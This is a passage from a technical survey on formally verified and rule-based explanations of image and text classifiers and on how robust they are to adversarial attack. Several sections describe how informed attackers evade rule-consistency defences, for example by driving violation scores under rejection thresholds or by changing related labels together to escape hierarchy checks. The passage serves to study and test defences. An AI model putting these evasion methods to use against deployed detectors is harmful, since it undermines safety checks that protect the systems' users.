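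A harder test used a residual network with five convolutional layers on colour photographs of 1,024 pixels, with ε = 2/255. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network. The batch method took about 32 minutes per picture and freed 476 pixels on average, leaving 548 fixed. The complete method should free at least as many, but its reported average is only 241, and *FAME* does not explain the drop.

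### Ruling out one particular mistake

ViTaX, the method in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026), saves effort by ruling out only one dangerous error, such as mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the score for the dangerous class. Starting from the top of the ranking, it looks for the largest group of pixels that can vary by ε, with the rest of the picture fixed, without the dangerous class overtaking the correct one. Binary search finds this group in about ten verifier calls for a 784-pixel picture.

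ViTaX's groups contained 121 pixels on average for digits and took 12 seconds to find. For road signs, they contained 31 features and took 47 seconds. On the same networks, VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, took 700 seconds for digits and 1,536 for road signs, and its explanations contained 472 and 765 features. ViTaX was faster, but the sizes are not comparable because VeriX lists features to keep fixed, whereas ViTaX lists features that may change. A ViTaX group therefore shrinks as ε grows. On one convolutional network, it fell from 476 pixels to 238 when ε rose from about 0.10 to 0.22.

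Wang and colleagues prefer small groups because they pinpoint where the model is vulnerable. But a small group gives less protection against an attacker, since the proof allows fewer pixels to change. An attacker can avoid the guarantee by altering any pixel outside the group. Even when only pixels in the group change, the proof rules out the model mistaking the stop sign for a 60 km/h sign, but not for something else.

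The largest model tested, a residual network with 693,802 parameters, took just over a minute per digit with a different solver, CP-Star. The soundness theorem for ViTaX assumes a solver that is always right about whether a group is safe, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the solver.

### The verifiers themselves

Progress on these explanations depends on progress in verification, which researchers measure in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes benchmarks that include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the tasks for this classifier allow changes to a single pixel, and others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Verifiers may not be able to handle every network in the benchmarks. The vision transformers have only two or three layers because their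 proposers considered larger ones too difficult.

One benchmark gives a better idea of the limits. It uses six image classifiers trained to be robust in a way that verifiers can prove. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, was given 10,000 robustness questions per network and up to 1,000 seconds for each. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions (5%), and on 14.3% of those for the most difficult network.

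A 5% failure rate is tolerable for counting the pictures a network handles robustly, because each picture needs only one answer, but explaining a single picture may require hundreds. If one in twenty of the 784 tests for a digit ran for the full 1,000 seconds, the slow tests alone would take about 11 hours.

A proof also covers only the model as the verifier encodes it. The deployed model can give slightly different numbers because it rounds its calculations differently.

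### Rules that ignore implausible inputs

Background knowledge offers another way to shorten a proved rule. Suppose ξ(x) is true for every input that could plausibly occur. The condition for an explanation then becomes

if ξ(x), xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X and ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) = c.

The proof has fewer inputs to cover, so it may need to fix fewer features. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a record describing an elderly person of a fairly young age. They note that formal explainability researchers had already studied constraints that rule out such records but, as far as they knew, robustness researchers had not.

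With the stop sign, one might add the knowledge that no sign is both an octagon and a triangle, in the form

octagonal + triangular ≤ 1.

At ε = 0.3, the explanation was {octagonal, triangular}. If the octagonal score stays at 0.55, the new constraint caps the triangular score at its original value of 0.45. The lowest possible sum with the other three features free is now 0.25, so the explanation shrinks to {octagonal}.

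An attacker can violate the constraint, because it holds for signs but not for the detectors' scores. Lowering "red" and "lettered" by 0.3 each and raising "triangular" by 0.1 brings the sum to −0.05, so the model no longer outputs "stop sign", even though the attack stays within ε and leaves the "octagonal" score unchanged. The introduction attacks described earlier produce such combinations of scores.

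Background knowledge is safe to use when something enforces it. If a lender's software rejects contradictory applications before they reach the model, the proof does not need to cover them. Constraints learned from the training data are much riskier, because a combination may be missing from the data only because nobody has tried it yet. Proofs or estimates that assume a distribution of likely inputs carry the same risk because, as Izza and Marques-Silva point out, a distribution makes some inputs improbable but does not prevent them.

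### Can anyone prove that a classifier is robust?

Izza and Marques-Silva also criticise robustness checking more generally. If a model puts two inputs in different classes, the class must change somewhere on the straight line between them, and the input at that point has neighbours of another class arbitrarily close to it. So no classifier with numerical inputs is robust everywhere, unless it gives every input the same class.

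One example is a model with a single feature, trained on the values 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. It classifies all five correctly and switches class at about 0.6946. A verifier would prove it robust at 0.7 for any perturbation size ε below 0.0054, but at 0.6946 it is not robust for any ε above zero.

The experiments tested 13 image networks with binarized weights or activations for such failures. For every network, a solver found two inputs that differed in a single feature and got different classes. The slowest search took 158 seconds. The inputs did not have to look like real pictures, so the results confirm the argument about boundaries but don't show that an attacker could change the class of a given photograph by changing one feature.

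They conclude that attempts to certify robustness are futile, and that competitions which test a sample of inputs reach false conclusions when they find a network robust. The second claim goes too far, because by their own definition local robustness is a property of a model at one input, and a proof for that input remains valid however the model behaves on others. Their argument does show that no number of such proofs can prove the whole classifier robust. They still recommend robustness verifiers as tools for computing explanations.

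Distance-restricted rules are also proved only within a distance ε of one input. A developer who proves a rule for each of 10,000 test pictures has proved nothing about a picture further than ε from all of them. A new picture needs a new proof, which can take an hour or more for the larger networks. For a picture exactly on a boundary between classes, the explanation cannot be empty, however small ε is.

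The new picture may also be one that an attacker has already altered. Suppose the attacker changed a stop sign by at most ε and the model now outputs "speed limit". If someone computes an explanation for the altered picture with the same ε, the proof must account for the original stop sign. The model classifies the original differently, so the explanation must fix at least one pixel that the attacker changed. The proof then correctly shows that the model will keep outputting "speed limit" as long as the fixed pixels keep their values from the altered picture and the others change by at most ε.

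## Using rules to detect and repair attacked inputs

A proof computed for an altered picture describes the model correctly but doesn't show that the picture was altered. Checking the model's outputs against known rules about the world sometimes detects the alteration, because an attack that changes one output often leaves related outputs unchanged, and the resulting combination may fit no real object. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model classifies a picture as a dog, but its explanation lists wings and plumage.

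These rules come from people or from labelled data, so they describe objects such as dogs and road signs rather than the network. When the network's outputs contradict a rule, at least one output is probably wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. A system can reject the picture, assume the class is right and change the concepts, or assume most of the concepts are right and use them to choose the class.

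### Rejecting contradictory outputs

Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, describe the rejection method that the LEN researchers used in their experiment with attacked birds. It is meant for classifiers that can give a picture several labels at once. Their toy example has four labels and four rules:

- cat → animal
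- motorbike → vehicle
- vehicle → ¬animal
- cat ∨ animal ∨ motorbike ∨ vehicle

Product logic turns each rule into a penalty. For cat → animal, the penalty is

cat × (1 − animal),

which is high only if the score for "cat" is high and the score for "animal" is low. For the last rule, the penalty is the product of (1 − score) over all four labels. A weighted sum of the penalties gives the picture's violation score. The table works this out for a photograph of a motorbike, with invented label scores and a weight of 1 for every rule.

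| | Cat | Animal | Motorbike | Vehicle | Violation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean picture | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Attack that raises only "cat" much | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Attack that removes every label | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Attack that turns the motorbike into a consistent cat | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The method rejects a picture if its violation score exceeds a threshold. Melacci and colleagues set the threshold so that it rejects 10% of ordinary pictures held out from training, which is a lot if attacks are rare.

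Without the fourth rule, an attacker could avoid rejection by switching off every label, since the other three rules would then never fire.

The penalties also enter the training objective,

(error on labelled pictures) + λ × (average violation score),

where λ sets how much the rules count. Computing a penalty takes no labels, so unlabelled pictures can contribute too. On held-out animal photographs, this training reduced the average violation score of one network from 0.38 to 0.09, and the F1 score rose from 98.6% to 99.2%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes and 20 broader groups, violation fell from 0.96 to 0.44 and F1 rose from 59.3% to 64.0%.

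However, if training made the outputs satisfy the rules as well on strange inputs as on ordinary ones, the violation score could not be used to distinguish them. Melacci and colleagues call such outputs "strongly paired" with respect to the rules, and they prefer soft penalties to hard constraints partly for this reason.

### Attackers who know the rules

Melacci and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker. The uninformed attacker doesn't know about the rules or the rejection step and builds the attack on a substitute model. The informed attacker knows the whole system and adds the violation score to the attack's loss, to find a picture whose predicted labels are wrong but break few rules.

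The doctoral thesis *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, 2023) covers the same method and shows both attacks on a photograph of an albatross. The uninformed attack makes the classifier output "ostrich", but the violation score stays above the threshold, so the method rejects the picture. The informed attack also reaches "ostrich", then keeps lowering the violation score until it drops below the threshold and the method accepts the picture.

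According to Melacci and colleagues, an attacker who knows the rules can bypass the defence but needs to change the picture more. They leave open how hard it would be for a real attacker to work out the rules. Rules such as "cats are animals" can't be very hard to work out, and an attacker can read the rules if they are also published as an explanation.

### AGAIN: changing the concepts to fit the class

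AGAIN, a system by Li and colleagues, is designed to repair an explanation after an attack. It consists of a concept bottleneck model and a factor graph, which is a network of rules. Each concept and each class is a variable in the graph. Each rule is a factor linked to the variables it mentions. The factor equals 1 if those variables satisfy the rule and 0 if they don't. Each rule also has a weight between 0 and 1 that expresses confidence in it.

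Li and colleagues built rules for the bird dataset CUB from scores that bird experts had given each pair of species and concept, on a scale from 0 to 100. A score near 100 became a coexistence rule, concept ↔ species, and a score near 0 became an exclusion rule, concept ⊕ species. The symbol ⊕ means that exactly one of the two is true. Pairs of concepts got similar rules if their scores across species were strongly correlated. The graph has 11,300 rules that link a concept to a species and 3,763 that link two concepts.

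(Taken literally, these rules can't all hold. If crows and ravens both have black wings, a picture of a crow satisfies black wings ↔ crow but breaks black wings ↔ raven. The software may check only the rules for the predicted species, but the paper doesn't explain how it handles such conflicts.)

To check a picture, AGAIN rounds the concept scores at 0.5 and adds up the weights of the satisfied rules. Call this sum S. The probability of the observed concepts, given the class, is

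exp(S) / Z,

where Z adds up exp(S) over every possible combination of concepts. The explanation passes if its probability is more than 0.9 times the highest that any combination reaches. Z appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

S > S_max + ln 0.9 ≈ S_max − 0.105.

One broken rule with a weight above 0.105 is therefore enough to flag an explanation, if some other combination of concepts would satisfy all the rules.

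The stop sign from the section on concept attacks shows how the repair works. After the confounding attack, which removes some concepts and adds others, the model still output "stop sign" but reported a triangle and no octagon. Suppose the graph has three rules:

| Rule | Weight | After the attack | With "octagonal" restored | With "triangular" removed | With both changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
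| octagonal ↔ stop sign | 0.9 | Broken | Satisfied | Broken | Satisfied |
| triangular ⊕ stop sign | 0.8 | Broken | Broken | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| octagonal ⊕ triangular | 0.6 | Satisfied | Broken | Broken | Satisfied |
| Sum S | | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The sum is 0.6 and the highest possible sum is 2.3, so AGAIN flags the explanation. It then visits each broken rule, tries flipping the concepts in it, and keeps the flip that raises S the most. Here it restores "octagonal" for one rule and removes "triangular" for the other. Finally, it makes all the selected changes together, leaves the other concept scores as they were, and computes the class again. (The paper's main text has the program visit the satisfied rules, but the pseudocode visits the broken ones, as it must for the repair to make sense.)

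### The comparison on birds

Li and colleagues ran confounding attacks on the bird classifiers. AGAIN flagged between 97.2% and 99.3% of the attacked pictures, depending on the attack and its size, and passed 98.7% of the clean ones. The table shows how well the reported concepts and classes satisfied the graph's rules, scored out of 100. The values of ε presumably refer to the 255 brightness levels of an image file.

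| System | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain bottleneck model | 96.3 | 89.2 | 77.4 | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| The same with adversarial training | 93.4 | 92.9 | 85.6 | 75.6 | 59.6 |
| LEN | 96.4 | 89.1 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| Rejection method of Melacci and colleagues | 96.2 | 91.2 | 85.6 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
| AGAIN | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 91.5 |

These figures are for "known" attacks, the kind used in the adversarial training. Against an unknown kind at ε = 32, the adversarially trained model scored 39.7, about as low as the plain one, while AGAIN scored 92.1. This result is the main argument for using rules, which don't depend on prior examples of the attack.

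The LEN did no better than the plain model, and there was no reason to expect it to, because its formulas connect concepts to classes and nothing in it corrects the concepts. The rejection method's score of 73.7 is hard to interpret because the method is supposed to refuse suspicious pictures, and the score doesn't show how many it would have refused.

The scale exaggerates small differences. The score is essentially exp(S) divided by its largest possible value, so breaking a single rule of weight 1 lowers a picture's score from 100 to 37. The LEN's score of 40.4 corresponds to breaking rules with a total weight of about 0.9, not to breaking 60% of the more than 15,000 rules.

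A more serious problem is that AGAIN uses the same graph to repair its explanations and to score them. A program that ignored the picture and looked up the standard concepts for the predicted species would score close to 100. Li and colleagues also ran a fairer test, comparing the reported concepts with the labels in the dataset. From clean pictures to ε = 32, the share of correct concepts fell from 97.7% to 79.9% for the LEN and from 98.2% to 80.3% for the rejection method, but only from 97.5% to 93.6% for AGAIN. The repair therefore recovered much of what the attack had hidden.

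None of these figures measures faithfulness. The experts' rules describe birds, and Li and colleagues didn't check whether the LEN's own formulas still matched its decisions. A LEN's formulas could match or contradict its decisions on attacked pictures whether it scored 40 or 96 on the experts' rules.

### When the class is wrong

AGAIN repairs the concepts without checking whether the class is correct. Li and colleagues assume that the attack does not change the class, and they acknowledge that a wrong class leads to wrong repairs.

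That assumption excludes the most familiar kind of attack. Suppose an attacker makes the model output "speed limit" for a real stop sign, but the detectors still report a red octagon. This contradiction is a useful warning, but AGAIN would resolve it by removing "octagonal" and perhaps adding "circular", so the explanation would support the wrong class. AGAIN then recomputes the class from the repaired concepts, so it is unlikely to recover "stop sign".

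AGAIN often predicts the wrong class even without an attack. It identified the right species in 62.5% of clean bird photographs and 59.6% of those attacked at ε = 32. If it flags nearly every attacked photograph, roughly two in five repairs start from the wrong species. Even so, 93.6% of the repaired concepts were correct, probably because the model tends to confuse species that look alike.

### Whose reasoning does a repaired explanation describe?

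In the stop-sign example, the detectors reported a triangle and AGAIN reports an octagon. The repaired explanation describes the sign correctly but not the original network's reasoning, because that network reached "stop sign" from scores that included a high value for "triangular" and a low one for "octagonal".

One can also treat the network and the graph together as the model. The last step computes the final class from the repaired concepts, so a rule that matches that step remains faithful, as in any bottleneck model. This defence is legitimate but narrow. The graph set the concept to "octagonal" because the network had already output "stop sign", so the class helped produce the concepts that explain it. The more concepts AGAIN replaces this way, the closer the explanation comes to describing stop signs in general.

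A developer who wants to know why the detectors failed needs the original scores, and a doctor reading an explanation of an X-ray may need to know that the program changed it. Showing both versions would serve them better than silently replacing the original.

### Attacks that keep every output consistent

A consistency check uses only the classifier's outputs, so it must accept any combination of outputs that real pictures produce. An attacker can therefore pass the check, however strict its threshold, by altering a motorbike picture so that its outputs match those of an ordinary cat. The check can only make the attack harder, because the attacker has to change more outputs within the same perturbation budget.

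*Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) tests a check that flags a picture if its predicted labels don't fit a hierarchy, as when the classifier reports a vehicle but no particular kind of vehicle. The hierarchy covers the labels of two photograph collections and is taken from WordNet, a dictionary database that records, for example, that a bicycle is a wheeled vehicle.

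To hide a bicycle from this check, an attacker also has to remove the labels "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle", unless the picture contains another vehicle that justifies them. Mahmood and Elhamifar wrote an algorithm that finds this larger set of labels. They then compared attacks on the target label alone with attacks on the whole set. They ran each attack in two versions, one that ignored the remaining labels and one that tried to hold them fixed. For one of their three classifiers, the table shows the percentage of successful attacks that a check of the whole hierarchy flagged.

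| Labels the attack changes | Remaining labels | Pascal VOC (35 labels) | NUS-WIDE (116 labels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target only | Ignored | 71.9 | 95.2 |
| Target only | Held fixed | 94.9 | 84.2 |
| Target and related labels | Ignored | 45.0 | 84.3 |
| Target and related labels | Held fixed | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The fully consistent attack completely evaded the check on all three classifiers and still changed the target label in at least 93.3% of pictures. Its budget was 0.004, which is about one brightness level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. One of the classifiers had explicitly learned relationships between labels, but this did not protect it.

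At this budget, staying consistent with the rules made the attack barely harder, whereas Melacci and colleagues found that it required a larger change to the input. The two results are compatible because removing a bicycle and its parent categories pushes closely related outputs in the same direction, while turning an albatross into a consistent ostrich means removing some properties and adding others. A check may be more useful when its rules force the attacker to make changes that work against each other.

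Some evidence suggests that attacks interfere with each other in this way. *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021) notes that noise meant to defeat one concept's classifier can affect the classifiers for unrelated concepts. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, report that trying to hold the other labels fixed can pull the search in nearly the opposite direction from the attack, making the attack less effective. They developed a new attack to avoid this problem.

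The same issue arises for tabular data. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) argues that adversarial examples that break known relationships between features pose no risk, because a defender can detect them. It concludes that a realistic test must use an attacker who learns and obeys the constraints. By that standard, the AGAIN results are incomplete, since the confounding attack ignores the graph's rules. An attacker who must keep the class fixed has little room to corrupt the concepts while obeying those rules. An attacker who may also change the class could aim for another species' complete set of concepts.

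### Letting the class survive a few wrong concepts

A model can also tolerate some wrong concepts without repairing them. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* studies a bottleneck model in which a network estimates the probability of each attribute value, such as "red" or "circle". A second component, the probabilistic circuit, gives the probability of each class for each combination of attribute values. To classify a picture, the model averages these class probabilities over all combinations, weighting each combination by its probability for that picture.

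The paper proves that the class probabilities can't shift by more than the probabilities of the attribute combinations do, so the circuit adds no weakness of its own. This bound follows from a general fact about probabilities and would hold for any fixed last step that converts each combination of attributes into class probabilities. If the attributes are independent given the picture, the total shift is at most the sum of the shifts in the individual attributes. The bound limits the damage only if the attribute network is robust.

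The robust version, RNPC, changes how the model combines the two components. Take a no-entry sign with the attributes red, circle and slash. If an attack changes the predicted colour, most of the probability moves to "blue, circle, slash", which matches no sign in the data. RNPC counts this combination towards "no entry" because it differs from the no-entry combination in only one attribute. The number of wrong attributes it can absorb is

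r = ⌊(d − 1) / 2⌋,

where d is the smallest number of attributes in which any two classes differ and the brackets mean rounding down. Codes that correct errors in digital messages use the same formula.

Suppose the only other sign is blue, square and marked with an arrow, so d = 3 and r = 1. The table shows the probability that at least two of the three attributes match the no-entry sign.

| | Red | Circle | Slash | At least two match |
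| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean picture | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.972 |
| Attack on colour | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.828 |
| Attack on colour and shape | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.172 |

When one attribute is attacked, "no entry" is still the closest match by a wide margin. When two are attacked, the same tolerance helps the attacker, because the attacked picture is closer to the other sign.

A second theorem compares upper limits on the damage. The original model's limit can be larger than RNPC's by a factor of half the number of possible attribute combinations, which is a factor of 500 for three digits. But the theorem assumes that the attribute network is randomised and satisfies differential privacy, a strict cap on how much its output probabilities can change with the input. Ordinary networks don't satisfy this automatically. RNPC's lower limit also doesn't prove that it does better on a given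 picture.

In the experiments, all the models were at least 98.5% accurate on clean pictures. One task was to add five handwritten digits, with each digit as an attribute. When an attacker altered the prediction for one digit with a budget of 0.11, the original model's accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. RNPC is designed to withstand attacks on at most two digits in this task. With two digits attacked, it was up to 37 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative, but its advantage tended to shrink when more were attacked.

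These tasks suited the method because the researchers restricted the data to attribute combinations that differ in at least three to five attributes, depending on the task. Real road signs can differ by less. Speed-limit signs for 30 and 50 differ only in the number, so d = 1 and r = 0, and RNPC could not tolerate even one wrong attribute.

On a selection of real road signs, RNPC did only about as well as the original model, even though any two classes differed in at least three attributes. An attack on one attribute also damaged the predictions for the others. In these data, every diamond-shaped sign is white, so the network may have learned to recognise the colour from the shape. Training on pictures that had each been attacked on one randomly chosen attribute reduced the damage to the other attributes and made both models more robust.

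Tolerance also becomes useless beyond a certain point. When the researchers let RNPC ignore errors in all five digits, its accuracy was 29.9% on both clean and attacked pictures, because its predictions no longer depended on the picture and so no attack could change them.

Protecting the class in this way makes a simple explanation less faithful. After the attack on colour, RNPC still outputs "no entry" although the attribute network no longer reports "red", so the rule red ∧ circle ∧ slash ↔ no entry fails on a picture that the model classified correctly. A rule that comes closer to RNPC's behaviour in the two-sign example is

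(red ∧ circle) ∨ (red ∧ slash) ∨ (circle ∧ slash) ↔ no entry.

This rule describes the model better, even though it is a worse definition of a no-entry sign. Someone who extracted rules only from clean pictures could easily miss it.

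## How to test whether rules survive attack

Researchers usually test a rule by measuring its fidelity on ordinary data, which can't reveal failures that occur only under attack. *UNAD+* (2026), for example, describes a detector of unknown network attacks whose second stage is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. To explain the forest, its developers fitted a single tree to the forest's outputs, and the two agreed more than 99% of the time on both datasets. This is useful evidence about ordinary traffic, but not about traffic that an intruder has shaped to exploit a disagreement between the two.

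### Why clean fidelity can't reveal a brittle rule

In the earlier example of the tinted stop sign, every octagonal sign in the clean pictures was also red. Adding more clean pictures would therefore not have distinguished the rule octagonal ↔ stop sign from the rule red ∧ octagonal ↔ stop sign, although the tint broke each rule in turn.

Adding random changes to the test inputs helps only a little. Infidelity, a measure that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, does this for explanations that score features. It is the average of

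(φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²,

where s is the model's output, φ is the list of feature scores and I is a random change from a distribution that the tester chooses. The first term is the change in output that the explanation predicts, and the bracket is the change that occurs. Suppose one change in a thousand makes the prediction wrong by 1 and all the others are predicted exactly. Infidelity is then 0.001, which looks excellent, but an attacker would pick the one bad change.

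*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists a measure that comes closer. It is the difference between a surrogate's fidelity on original inputs and its fidelity on altered ones, which can be adversarial. But a difference between two averages can hide failures. If an attack creates 50 new disagreements between rule and model and removes 50 old ones, the difference is zero.

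### A test protocol

A more informative test could go like this:

1. Freeze the model, the concept detectors, their cut-offs and the rules.
2. State the perturbation budget, the distance measure and what the attacker knows.
3. Start from inputs on which the rule and the model agree, including some on which the rule does not fire.
4. Attack the class, the rule's antecedent, and the agreement between rule and class, each in a separate run.
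5. Count every combination of outcomes.
6. Repeat the attacks with an attacker who knows how the test works.

Without the first step, an explainer could fit a new rule to each attacked input, and the old rule would never be tested. Running the explainer again tests the explanation's stability instead of the old rule's faithfulness.

For the second step, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what an attacker might have access to in a defended model: its architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, any randomness it uses, and its answers to queries. It recommends giving the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. For a rule, the list should also include the rule itself, the detectors and their cut-offs. The budget shouldn't include the time an attack takes because, as the same paper points out, a model isn't more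 robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

The three attacks in step 4 need different objectives. The attack on the class lowers the score for "stop sign". The attack on the antecedent moves the score for "red and octagonal" across its cut-off, whatever happens to the class. For the attack on agreement, let a be the antecedent's score and s the class score, both between 0 and 1. In the fuzzy logic described earlier, the degree to which rule and class disagree is

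max( min(a, 1 − s), min(1 − a, s) ).

The first term is high when the rule fires but the model doesn't predict the class, and the second is high when the model predicts the class but the rule doesn't fire. A clean stop sign with a = 0.80 and s = 0.95 gives 0.05 for the first term and 0.20 for the second. A gradient attack on the whole formula would follow only the larger term, so it would push down a concept's score and might never push down the class score. It is safer to attack each term separately and then check the model's actual decision.

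The tester should also record the intermediate pictures from each attack. With the tinted sign, the rule red ∧ octagonal ↔ stop sign failed when the tint was slight, then became faithful again when a stronger tint changed the class. A tester who saved only the final picture from an attack meant to change the class would miss this failure.

The last step matters because *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found little value in tests against attackers who ignore the defence. It also warns against running standard attacks with default settings, since their designers tuned them on older defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, even though the defences' designers had tried to adapt their own attacks to them. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, so a tester can't apply one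 strong attack program unchanged to every kind of rule.

### 500 attacked stop signs

Suppose a tester has 500 pictures of stop signs. The model classifies them all correctly, and the rule red ∧ octagonal ↔ stop sign fires on every one. An attack on the class then changes the model's output on 300 pictures, and the rule stops firing on 240 of those. The other 200 pictures keep their class, and the rule still fires on 150 of them.

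| | Model still outputs "stop sign" | Model outputs another class | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule fires | 150 | 60 | 210 |
| Rule does not fire | 50 | 240 | 290 |
| Total | 200 | 300 | 500 |

Three common measures follow from the table:

- Accuracy is 200 / 500 = 40%.
- Fidelity is (150 + 240) / 500 = 78%.
- Precision is 150 / 210 = 71%.

The 40% accuracy measures only the model's performance. It would be the same whether the rule agreed with the model on all 500 pictures or on none.

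The rule and the model agree on 390 of the 500 pictures, a fidelity of 78%, but on 240 of those 390 they both mistake a real stop sign for something else. The model is right on only 38% of the pictures where the two agree (150 of 390) and on 45% of those where they disagree (50 of 110), so agreement is not a sign that the model is correct. A rule that never fired would have a fidelity of 60% on these pictures.

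Precision leaves out the 290 pictures on which the rule no longer fires. On 50 of them, the model still outputs "stop sign" without detecting a red octagon, which breaks the two-way rule. Precision also doesn't show that the rule's coverage of the full set of pictures has dropped from 100% to 42%.

Another attack could give the same accuracy and fidelity but different failures. If the rule still fired on all 200 unchanged pictures and on 110 of the changed ones, accuracy would again be 40% and fidelity 78%. But the one-way rule, red ∧ octagonal → stop sign, would fail on 110 pictures instead of 60. The four counts show this difference, so a tester should publish them with the percentages.

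Suppose a developer rejects every picture on which the rule and the predicted class disagree. This check catches only 60 of the 300 wrong classifications. An attacker who knows about the check would try to make the antecedent false on those 60 as well. If the attacker succeeds, fidelity rises to 90% and precision to 100%, while accuracy stays at 40% and the check catches no errors.

All 500 pictures show stop signs, so testing on them can't uncover the attack that makes a yield sign look like a red octagon to the detectors and a stop sign to the model. Finding that attack requires starting from pictures of other signs.

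The attack on agreement may make the rule and model disagree on pictures where the attack on the class did not. Suppose it succeeds on 180 pictures, 70 of which are among the 110 disagreements in the table. The tester has then found disagreements on 110 + 180 − 70 = 220 of the 500 pictures. Worst-case fidelity, the share of pictures on which rule and model agree after every permitted change, is therefore at most 56%. A margin of error would account for chance in the choice of the 500 pictures, but not for the possibility that a better attack exists.

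### Compliance without detection

A weakness of rule compliance is that it counts a one-way rule as satisfied whenever the rule doesn't fire, since the rule fails only where it fires and the class is gone. In the same table, the rule is satisfied on 440 of the 500 attacked pictures (88%), but on 290 of those 440 this is only because it doesn't fire.

Dankworth and colleagues ran a control attack designed to satisfy rules instead of breaking them. Under this attack, VGG-16's compliance on traffic signs was 1.0, the highest possible value, but the network misclassified every picture. The eight two-way rules covered eight kinds of sign. If a network puts a stop sign in a class that none of the rules mentions, and the detectors report none of the required combinations of concepts, all eight rules are satisfied.

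Compliance can even rise because detectors fail. After retraining with ordinary adversarial examples, VGG-16's compliance on clean signs went up from 0.910 to 0.955. Meanwhile the average F1 score of its detectors for symbols, such as the number on a speed-limit sign, went down from 0.653 to 0.009. If the detector for "30" never fires, the rule for a 30 km/h sign is satisfied on every picture that the network puts in another class. Reporting how often each antecedent fires, before and after the attack, would expose this. (AGAIN's satisfaction score has a different flaw, since the same rules repair the explanations and grade them.)

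*Unifying VXAI* also lists a test that breaks a rule's conditions and checks whether the prediction changes. The test would expose a rule whose conditions are unrelated to the decision. But a low score doesn't prove a one-way rule is false, because the model may have another sufficient reason for the same class. The customer who came to a cheap restaurant on a weekend satisfied two rules for "wait", so breaking one didn't change the prediction.

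### Should the explanation change?

Many tests compare the explanation before an attack with the one after it and treat similarity as a virtue. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) does so with cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of feature scores point in the same direction. On data about phishing websites, the explanations of its system, XSEC, changed less than LIME's. (Readers should check the definitions in such tests. The "attack success rate" here is the share of samples whose label stays the same.)

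Similarity is a reasonable goal only if the model's reasoning stays the same. Suppose an attack makes a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit because it now detects a circle instead of an octagon. The old local rule was red ∧ octagonal → stop sign, and an accurate new one is red ∧ circular → speed limit. The two antecedents share one concept out of three, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.33, while an explainer that still gave "red ∧ octagonal" after the attack would score 1.

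Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, propose the opposite test. They argue that if a small change to a text makes the model change its answer, the model's reasoning must have changed too, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. An explainer that ranks the words of a text gives one ranking before the attack and another after it. Their measure, adversarial sensitivity, is the distance

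d = 1 − (τ + 1) / 2,

where τ is the correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings give 0, unrelated ones about 0.5 and reversed ones 1.

The researchers attacked two language models on three sets of texts by replacing words with similar ones, misspelling words, and changing details such as names and numbers. They kept only altered texts on which the model gave its new answer with at least 70% confidence, then tested six explainers. The table shows results for one model, BERT, on short texts labelled positive or negative. Comprehensiveness, an older measure, is the drop in the model's score when the tester deletes the words the explainer ranks highest.

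| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | Sensitivity, replaced words | Sensitivity, misspelled words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The two measures disagree about the gradient methods. The plain gradient beats gradient × input on comprehensiveness but has by far the lowest sensitivity.

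Manna and Sett describe their test as necessary but not sufficient, meaning that it can reject an unfaithful explainer but can't confirm a faithful one. Even an explainer that ranked words at random would score about 0.5, well above the plain gradient. The high scores may also result from having only two classes, because an explainer that scores words for the predicted class could largely reverse its ranking when the class flips, whether or not it identifies what caused the flip. Consistent with this, all the explainers except the plain gradient scored lower on news articles, which have more than two classes.

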